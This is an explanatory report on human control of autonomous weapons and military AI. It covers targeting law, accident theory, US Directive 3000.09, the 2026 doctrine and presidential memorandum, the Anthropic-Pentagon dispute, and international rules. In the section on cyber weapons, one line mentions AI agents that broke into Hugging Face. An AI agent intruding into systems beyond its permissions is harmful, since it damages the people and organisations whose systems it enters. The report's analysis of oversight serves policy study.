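The legal argument for human control relies on two rules. Distinction requires attackers to target fighters and military objects, not civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Applying either rule requires judgement about the particular situation, and a person must make that judgement if software cannot do so reliably.

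Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, recounts an incident from the Kosovo war. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a remotely guided weapon at coordinates where they expected to find a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the weapon's camera picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. A weapon that only flew to its coordinates would have hit the church.

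The software may improve, which would weaken this argument. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, judged that the robots of the time could not adjust properly to the facts of a battlefield, where they would have to distinguish civilians who appear to be involved in armed resistance from those who do not. Recognition software has advanced since then, but better recognition helps more with distinction than with proportionality, because there is no agreed scale for weighing the destruction of a radar against the deaths of a family, and so no set of right answers for a model to learn from.

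The need for judgement also depends on where a weapon is used. Scharre thinks armed forces could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in limited situations, such as under the sea or against military vehicles where there are no civilians. Another objection is that a commander can make the legal judgement before launch. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Roorda argues that following NATO's targeting procedures keeps enough control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself.

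Some evidence supports controlling the whole process. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, cites the international force in Afghanistan, which from 2009 took more account of civilians when planning operations, for example by studying normal daily life in an area. CNA found that these efforts reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions.

However, a judgement made before launch can go out of date. Scharre compares two weapons to show how much flight time matters. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for radars for over two and a half hours. The officer who launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will find, or who will be near that radar when the drone strikes.

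### Accidents that nobody foresaw

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents in the 1980s. Scharre applies it to weapons, and the argument runs as follows:

1. In a complex system, the parts can interact in more ways than its designers can foresee.
2. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next before people have time to understand and intervene.
3. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have a serious accident eventually, even if such accidents are rare.
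4. Autonomous weapons are likely to be both, and could do great damage before anyone corrected them.
5. Armed forces should therefore keep a person who can halt the weapon, or accept the risk of such an accident.

The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve then opened to release pressure and failed to close. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Rogers' engineers had similar trouble finding the cause of their outage in 2022.

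Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

Some scholars reply that well-run organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, operate dangerous systems for years with few accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) notes that research on military technology draws on this debate, and examines flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. Armed forces can correct such flaws, so the rate of accidents is not fixed. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it predicts that an accident will happen but not when. It gives a good reason to prepare for failure, but does not show how much speed an army should give up for safety.

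In war, opponents also try to cause failures, and their own systems react to yours. Scharre's closest civilian comparison is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by almost 10% within minutes. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but war has no regulator that could stop the fighting in the same way.

A person can sometimes stop a false alarm from escalating. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. But this is one memorable success, and a different officer might have passed on the alarm.

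People were in the loop when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Scharre does not claim that human operators prevent every failure, but he argues that these operators kept the two errors from becoming many more because they could see that something was wrong and stop firing. The record only partly supports him. After the first shootdown, crews kept their systems on standby, but nine days later a Patriot shot down the second aircraft for a different reason.

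### One fault in a hundred sites

Suppose a network has 100 radio sites, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the faults are independent, the operator should expect an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 failure a year. Now suppose that all 100 sites run the same program, and the only danger is a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing each year and disables every site. The average is still 0.01 × 100 = 1 failure a year, but the risk is very different because all 100 sites would fail together.

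| In one year | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failed sites | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one site fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

With independent faults, the operator loses a site in most years, and neighbouring sites can usually carry the traffic. The shared fault takes down the whole network once every 100 years on average. An operator that compares only average failures would see no difference between the two cases. Even if only a tenth of each site's risk came from a shared flaw, the chance of losing the whole network would be 0.1% a year, far higher than with independent faults.

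Scharre likewise argues that a flaw in one autonomous weapon probably exists in every other weapon of its type, so a whole fleet might attack the wrong targets at once. He considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake, because people in the same situation often reach different conclusions.

That is a good argument for variety, but people are less independent than it suggests. Patriot crews were all trained to trust the system, and officers looking at the same false map will tend to make the same error. A human reviewer protects against a shared fault only if she has different information from the software or reasons differently. A second program from another supplier could also provide some of this protection, if the two programs do not rely on the same model or data.

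### Speed, lost links and rivals

The argument from speed is that a state puts its own forces at risk if it insists on human approval, because some attacks arrive faster than a person can decide. In those cases, a weapon that waits for approval will lose to one that does not, and an enemy may well field the faster weapon. Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons but expected this pressure to be strong, because once one country has them, the others have a powerful incentive to follow.

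The argument is convincing for missile defence. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* describes systems that can respond on their own within set limits, because many simultaneous threats would overwhelm an operator. Even here, some systems keep a person involved. The American C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, tracks the threats and marks out zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

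Speed matters much less when an officer is choosing as a target a building that has stood in the same place for years. An enemy's lack of restraint is a reason to match its speed where speed decides the outcome, but not to adopt a weapon that might attack one's own troops.

Jamming creates a harder problem, the lost-link dilemma. A drone that loses contact with its operator must either abort or act alone. If it always aborts, an enemy can defeat a whole fleet with jammers, but if it acts alone, nobody can correct it or call it back. For this reason, Sparrow expected enemies to attack communication links early.

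There are intermediate options for a drone that loses its link. It could continue only to a target that a person had already chosen, as Ukraine's security service says its drones did in Operation Spiderweb. Its permission to attack could also expire after a set time, since a truck that was alone on a road may later be parked outside a school. Under these rules, a person decides in advance what the drone does when the link fails, but nobody can respond to what it then encounters. The drone would also fail some missions that a fully autonomous one would have completed.

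### Precision and human error

Critics of human control also argue that people kill civilians through fear, fatigue, poor aim and sometimes malice. If a machine makes fewer such errors, requiring a human decision will lead to more deaths. Scharre accepts much of this, noting that guided weapons have greatly reduced civilian casualties and that automation can be more precise and reliable than a person. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, also takes the ethical case for autonomous targeting seriously.

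But a precise weapon can still hit the wrong target. The missile that struck the school in Minab may have hit the exact coordinates officers had set. A machine spares civilians only if it also selects targets better than people do, and no public evidence from combat shows that it does.

A weapon can also be precise with a person still involved. Scharre distinguishes three roles a person may have, which are guiding the weapon, judging whether force is justified, and stopping the weapon when something goes wrong. Software can take over the first and leave the other two to the person. He compares this to chess, where teams of people and computers used to beat either alone. But he adds that people contributed nothing in very fast games, and he expected the same to become true of slower games as the programs improved. Chess therefore offers little reason to think that people will always improve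 a machine's decisions. The better reasons for keeping people involved are that somebody must answer for a killing and that a person may notice when the machine's goal no longer makes sense.

### The irony of automation

A person can stop a failing system only if she still knows how it works. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The designer automates the easy parts and leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over in an emergency. But she gets little practice on ordinary days, and even less if the machine is reliable, so she loses the skill she needs in an emergency. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that the tasks left to the operator may not form a coherent job.

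The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows the danger. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Within 11 seconds the pilots realised they had lost their speed readings, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre partly blames confusing displays and automation. French investigators also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

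Telecommunications engineers who leave repairs to an AI for years may be unable to rebuild the network by hand when the AI fails. An operator can reduce this risk by having staff do some repairs themselves and practise handling failures in a simulator, but this gives up some of the expected savings from automation.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The rules may even do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame to the staff who use it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. He objects more to untested oversight than to human control. He studied civilian government, but his criticism applies equally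 to an army that relies on approvals without ever testing its reviewers.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the demand that people truly decide on and answer for the use of force. The term is widely used, but its definitions vary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for it, neither of which requires a person to approve each action.

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts changed in a way that mattered to those people, the system would act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gave the right answers in training, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

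The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think that responsibility lies with the commander, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, the condition fails because no one person understands both.

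Whether the Harpy meets the tracking condition depends on where the officer uses it. She wants to destroy enemy radars without excessive harm to civilians, but the weapon responds only to radar signals. If a radar stood beside a hospital, she would have a reason to hold back, but the Harpy would attack anyway. Over a stretch of sea with no civilian ships, she would have no such reason, so the weapon could meet the condition. Tracing requires an officer who knows how the weapon picks out a radar, how long it will search and whether she can recall it, and who accepts that she will answer for the result.

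A program that switches off idle radio sites can fail in the same way. The operator wants to save electricity without blocking emergency calls, but a program that relies only on a forecast will switch off sites during a flood that the forecast missed. It comes closer to meeting the tracking condition if it also monitors live demand and failed emergency calls, and turns sites back on when either rises. The tracing condition requires a named engineer who understands these rules and knows that she is responsible for them. An unannounced update from the supplier could immediately violate this condition, because her understanding would no longer match the program.

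The conditions are useful questions to ask about a design, but they do not measure control. People still have to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. Meeting the conditions also does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control of it, and that she is guilty for that reason.

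### Approval, limits and the power to stop

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that labels such as "human in the loop" often fail to describe how a system behaves, since one weapon may switch between needing human approval and acting without it during a mission. Asking when a person can change the outcome is more informative. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not settle that question. There are three main possibilities, and a system can combine them.

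| Form of control | When the person acts | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before each action | Time and independent evidence | She approves without checking |
| Limits set in advance | Before the system starts | Knowledge of what could go wrong | Conditions change, or the limits miss a danger |
| Stop and restore | After a fault appears | Fast detection, a working link and a saved good state | The harm is already done |

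Engineers cannot approve each network change when changes take milliseconds. A program that acts every 10 milliseconds makes 6,000 changes in the minute that an engineer might need to notice a problem and stop it. Control therefore has to come mainly from limits set in advance, such as caps on how far the program may change a setting and how many sites it may affect. The program also needs an automatic stop that returns the network to its last good settings when calls begin to fail, and engineers need a separate link so that they can do the same by hand. These safeguards suit fast changes because most can be reversed, although the harm from a missed emergency call may be permanent. Engineers can still approve slow changes that affect much of the network, such as the one that brought down Rogers, because an hour's delay would do little harm.

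A person with enough time and evidence to refuse should approve each target of lethal force, because nobody can reverse a death. Limits on area, time and type of target should still apply in case that person is wrong, and he or she should be able to call off the attack while the link to the weapon lasts. Defence against incoming missiles is the clearest exception, because the targets are objects and people may die if the system waits for approval. Limits set in advance and a supervisor who can halt the system are more suitable there. Elsewhere, if approval is required, some attacks will come too late or fail when an enemy jams the link. This disadvantage is greatest against moving targets at the front and smallest against fixed ones such as buildings, which officers can often study for days before an attack.

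## United States policy on autonomy in weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on weapons that select their own targets. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published one, so the 2023 text remains the published rule.

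### What the directive allows

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people believe US policy does one or the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of autonomous weapons. It adds that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any.

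The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages its own targets, even if a person supervises it and can override it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode therefore meets the definition, even with a crew watching the screen.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group is a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A drone that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the model defines a class of targets rather than a specific group. By this test, the HARM missile is semi-autonomous when its operator has chosen the radar it will attack, and the Harpy is autonomous because it searches a wide area for any radar.

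In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify potential targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon to impact, provided that an operator decides what to attack. Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on. Such a missile could therefore be autonomous if a crew fired it into an area without knowing what was there.

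Designers of all these weapons must ensure that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and the level may differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Service adds that human judgement means people deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who studies an area, sets limits on time and place, and then launches a drone that finds its own targets may have exercised enough judgement.

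This flexibility lets one policy cover both missile defence and attacks on the ground. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum level of human judgement, so two officials could disagree completely about how much a weapon requires, and the wording would not settle it.

### Lost communications

The 2012 directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, if they lost contact, from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule of this kind. It mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of weapon failure, along with jamming, coding errors and human mistakes.

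Two general rules still apply. First, a weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator. A drone without a link cannot request input, so it would have to stop if it could not stay within those limits. It does not have to stop merely because it has lost contact. Second, a weapon with any autonomous mode needs the approvals for autonomous weapons. A designer may therefore build a drone that selects its own targets when an enemy jams it, if senior officials agree.

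### Testing, and how closely projects follow the rules

Before a weapon enters service, the department must test its hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, which is central to Perrow's theory of accidents. The operator's screen must clearly show what the system is doing and how to switch functions on and off. If the software changes after the first operational tests, testers must confirm that its safety features still work. The armed service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests.

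These duties are demanding, but they do not require the lowest possible risk. The directive's glossary says the aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which it does not quantify, while still meeting the mission's objectives.

Some evidence suggests that projects do not always follow the department's guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and the auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most had taken at least initial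 steps to follow the guidelines.

The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are not binding. Some projects were tools rather than weapons, so the directive may not apply to them. But the directive requires monitoring for weapons, so if an official does not know whether a weapon will be monitored, the project may not be ready to enter service. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

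### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts four groups from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft from sudden or massed attacks, by engaging equipment and not people;
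- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

The second exemption covers much of missile defence. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and a legal review, and officials must record why the exemption applies. They can ask a working group for advice. If officials wrongly classify a weapon as semi-autonomous, it will never reach the senior reviewers.

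| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrated with the actual controls, training and procedures |
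| Testing | Plans are in place | Performance assessed in realistic conditions |
| Correcting faults | The design limits the chance and consequences of failure | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

In cases of "urgent military need", any of these officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The military must still test the weapon and obey the law of war, but a waiver means that senior officials do not check the tests. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

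Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is, or tell what share of proposals it has rejected. A Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

### One drone through the review

Suppose the army wants a drone that can search a 20-by-20-kilometre area for 45 minutes and destroy mobile rocket launchers. In the first design, an operator watches the video and marks each launcher. If the drone then loses its link to the operator, it can finish the attack alone. The drone is semi-autonomous because the operator selects the targets. Its developers record that classification, test the drone and obtain a legal review, but the three senior officials do not have to approve it.

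Jamming is then so heavy that operators rarely see a launcher before the link fails. The army asks for a second mode, in which a drone that has lost its link may attack any launcher of one model inside the square. A model is a class of targets, so this mode is autonomous. The whole weapon now needs senior approval, even if crews expect to use the new mode only occasionally. None of the exemptions applies, because the drone is attacking rather than defending and nobody can supervise it without a link.

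Before formal development, the reviewers ask how the drone stays within its square and its 45-minute limit, and how the design accounts for people and objects that are not targets. The developers propose limiting the second mode to areas where a commander has recent evidence that there are no civilians. The reviewers accept this, and testing begins. In one trial the drone attacks a crane lorry, which looks like a launcher from above. The engineers retrain the recognition software and repeat the tests. Before the drone enters service, the second group of officials examines the test results, the crews' training and the final legal review.

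If the officials approve, the drone may kill people without anyone having approved the particular attack, although human judgement has gone into choosing the area, time and target type. If the army wants the drone to attack command vehicles as well a year later, and this takes it substantially outside what the officials approved, both reviews start again. Commanders may not change the setting themselves, because the directive forbids them to use or modify a weapon in a way that needs approval without obtaining it.

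### Software that recommends or assigns targets

CSIS argues that the Pentagon still applies the directive mainly to drones and missiles, and proposes a definition that also covers software able to select and engage targets without human intervention. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, Tan (2026) also finds a gap in the definitions but would tighten them rather than start again.

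The directive covers more than this criticism suggests. If battle-management software chooses a target and sends a drone to strike it without anyone's approval, the drone is not semi-autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and the directive defines an operator as a person. Together, the drone and the software select and engage targets without an operator, so on a natural reading they are an autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system supports this reading, since it includes equipment related to the weapon. An official could still argue that the drone merely follows orders and the software is unarmed. CSIS is right that a clearer definition would prevent that argument.

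The gap is wider for software that only recommends targets. If an officer approves each recommendation, a person has formally selected the target. A weapon that includes such software is semi-autonomous, so it must meet the testing rules but does not need senior review. If the software is a separate intelligence tool, it is probably not a weapon system, so the directive would not apply. Such a tool could propose thousands of names for officers to approve in 20 seconds each and still fall outside the directive, though other rules on targeting and intelligence would apply.

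CSIS's definition would not close this second gap, because an officer's approval counts as human intervention. Its paper also suggests covering any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That would include recommendation software, but also logistics programs that decide which unit receives ammunition, and three senior officials could not usefully review them all. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates people or objects for attack, and require tests of how many wrong nominations human reviewers catch.

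The directive also excludes autonomous cyber weapons. An AI agent like those that broke into Hugging Face would need no approval under it, even if the military built the agent to attack an enemy's power stations.

### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026, without public notice, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it in June, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

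According to Bloomberg, the doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person initiates actions. A new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. It also has new material on reducing harm to civilians.

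The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". It added that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The Pentagon was describing present practice, so its statement does not contradict the doctrine's new chapter, which describes a possible future. But the assurance is weaker than a rule because the directive does not require this practice. The Pentagon also did not specify which decisions count as critical or how long the person has to make them.

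The new chapter does not by itself approve any weapon. If AI started attacks while a person only monitored it, the system would be a supervised autonomous weapon under the directive and would need both senior reviews unless it served an exempt defensive role. The doctrine matters more for its effect on developers, who may now design systems for monitoring from the start and leave out the time and information an officer would need to approve each attack.

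### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

Trump's order to update the directive is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum is addressed to fifteen officials, including the heads of the intelligence agencies, so it applies beyond the Pentagon. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum's aims as faster adoption of AI, the use of commercial and open-source technology, and systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear accountability.

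The controllability requirement, which CSIS paraphrases as being able to monitor outcomes and correct them, applies to AI systems themselves as well as to the weapons they direct, so it could cover targeting software that the directive does not. It does not require anyone to approve an action beforehand and, as CSIS summarises it, appears to set no time limit for corrections. Fixing a recognition model after its error has led to an attack on the wrong building would count as corrective action, even though it would come too late to protect the people inside.

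The memorandum also requires suppliers to get approval before disabling AI models that the government has deployed, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports. This directly addresses the risk that a supplier withdraws a service during an operation, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault in its model may have to wait for permission to switch it off. The requirement also cannot keep a model running if the supplier's computers fail, so the military would need its own copy or a second supplier.

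Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reprinted by Mondaq. They must do so as far as the law permits, either for breach of contract or "for convenience", a standard clause that lets the government end a contract without any breach. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that agencies can use a waiver to delay a termination for up to a year. A company that repeatedly insisted on limits to military use might fall under this requirement, though this is unclear from the quoted words.

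Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned clients that the planned update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he was partly concerned about the compressed timetable. The privacy group EPIC objected to the memorandum as a whole, which it said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) paid lip service to constitutional rights.

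The delay keeps the 2023 testing rules in place, which Gallego wanted to protect, but leaves the uncertainty about targeting software. After this update, the memorandum requires a review every year. Annual review suits a technology that changes quickly, but a weapon can take longer than a year to develop, so the standard its designers have to meet may change before they finish.

### The dispute with Anthropic

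The clauses on suppliers followed a public conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military, including on classified networks, but its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Hegseth ordered a new policy on the terms that AI suppliers must accept. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose.

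Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them and proper safeguards did not yet exist. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble scattered, lawfully purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a company could not dictate how it made operational decisions.

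The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. The contract wording OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The directive does not generally require human control of such weapons, so the clause excludes less than it may appear to.

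Anthropic sued in two courts and initially won temporary relief in only one. On 26 March, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which would violate the constitutional protection of free speech. She also said that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different procurement law. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the government's control over its AI supply during a war. Both rulings were provisional, and neither decided whether a supplier may restrict how an army uses its AI.

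### Who should decide which uses are acceptable

The government argues that Congress and the courts should set limits on military AI, because voters can remove a president and members of Congress but not the head of an AI company. A company that dislikes those limits can lobby for better ones. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander might have to check several contracts before using a system that combined their products, and could find in the middle of an operation that one of them forbade the next step. Ukraine's dependence on Starlink near Sevastopol shows how a private owner's decision can determine whether an operation goes ahead.

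No American law bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. If the Pentagon promises to use a model only for lawful purposes, it therefore still makes many of the important choices itself. The law of war applies, but it regulates the effects of an attack and does not specify how reliable a recognition model must be.

A supplier's strongest argument for refusing is reliability, because it knows its model's failures better than the customer does. A manufacturer that has tested an engine only for cars may refuse to sell it for aircraft, and few people would call that interference with aviation policy. The supplier also shares responsibility if its product kills the wrong people. If it refuses, the government can still buy from a competitor or build its own model.

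But a company may judge wrongly, or protect its reputation more than public safety, and outsiders often cannot inspect the tests behind its decision. Refusal also has more force when only a few companies make the most capable models, because if they all refused the same use, they would in effect set national policy.

The timing of a supplier's refusal matters a great deal. The military can plan around a limit that is in the contract from the start, and a commander who knows about the limit loses no control. But if the supplier adds a limit later, or enforces one by switching off a system in use, troops can be left without something they depend on. The government's case is strongest in this second situation, which the memorandum's bar on disabling models addresses. It gives much less support for punishing a company that openly declines a use before signing. The government can then choose another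 supplier, as Judge Lin observed.

### What Congress has made law

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons, through the annual defence authorisation act, and has not restricted their use. Under the act for 2024, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and explain why, so Congress should learn of a change even if the public does not. The act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

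The most recent act in force, recorded in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, adds a requirement that the Pentagon notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The yearly reports must now also cover legal reviews. These provisions make it harder to bypass the senior review secretly, but the committees receive the notice after the waiver has been issued, so a weapon could already be in use when they read it.

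Lawmakers have proposed stronger rules for 2027. A Senate committee has approved detailed provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and gives the department more discretion. A rule in the act would be harder to change than the directive because the Pentagon could not rewrite it alone.

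The Senate bill would also authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, similar to the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. The proposed command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations (Vincent, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command needs authorisation by Congress, but *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (National Law Review) argues that the president could create it under existing law but might need legislation for its special budget and purchasing powers.

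None of the 2027 provisions was law as of 17 November 2026, the date of Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House had passed its bill by 216 to 212 in July. The Senate had not taken up its own version since a procedural vote failed that month, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a final act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both bills expire, and committees led by Democrats will have to start again.

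## Other states and international rules on military autonomy

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but states agree that the law of armed conflict applies to them. Many governments have also made non-binding commitments on military AI. Negotiators in Geneva have agreed on elements of a possible new instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

### Existing law and weapon reviews

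The law of armed conflict binds the people who plan and order an attack, whatever weapon they use. Besides distinction and proportionality, it requires them to take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is military and calling off the attack if it turns out not to be. An officer who launches a drone that nobody can recall can't call off the attack later, so the officer has to make up for this beforehand, for example by choosing an area without civilians.

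Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, has more than 170 parties. Article 36 requires them to review any new weapon they develop or acquire and determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For example, a state might conclude that a drone that hunts for radars is lawful over open sea but not over a town. It could still buy the drone, provided it ordered its forces to keep the drone away from towns.

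Article 36 does not specify how states must conduct a review, give outsiders a right to inspect it or require states to publish the result. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, though the Pentagon conducts legal reviews under its own rules. AI adds two difficulties. Retraining a recognition model can change how a weapon behaves, and Article 36 does not specify how large a software change must be to require a new review. A state may also decide that software which only recommends targets is not a weapon or a method of warfare, and so never review it.

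### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

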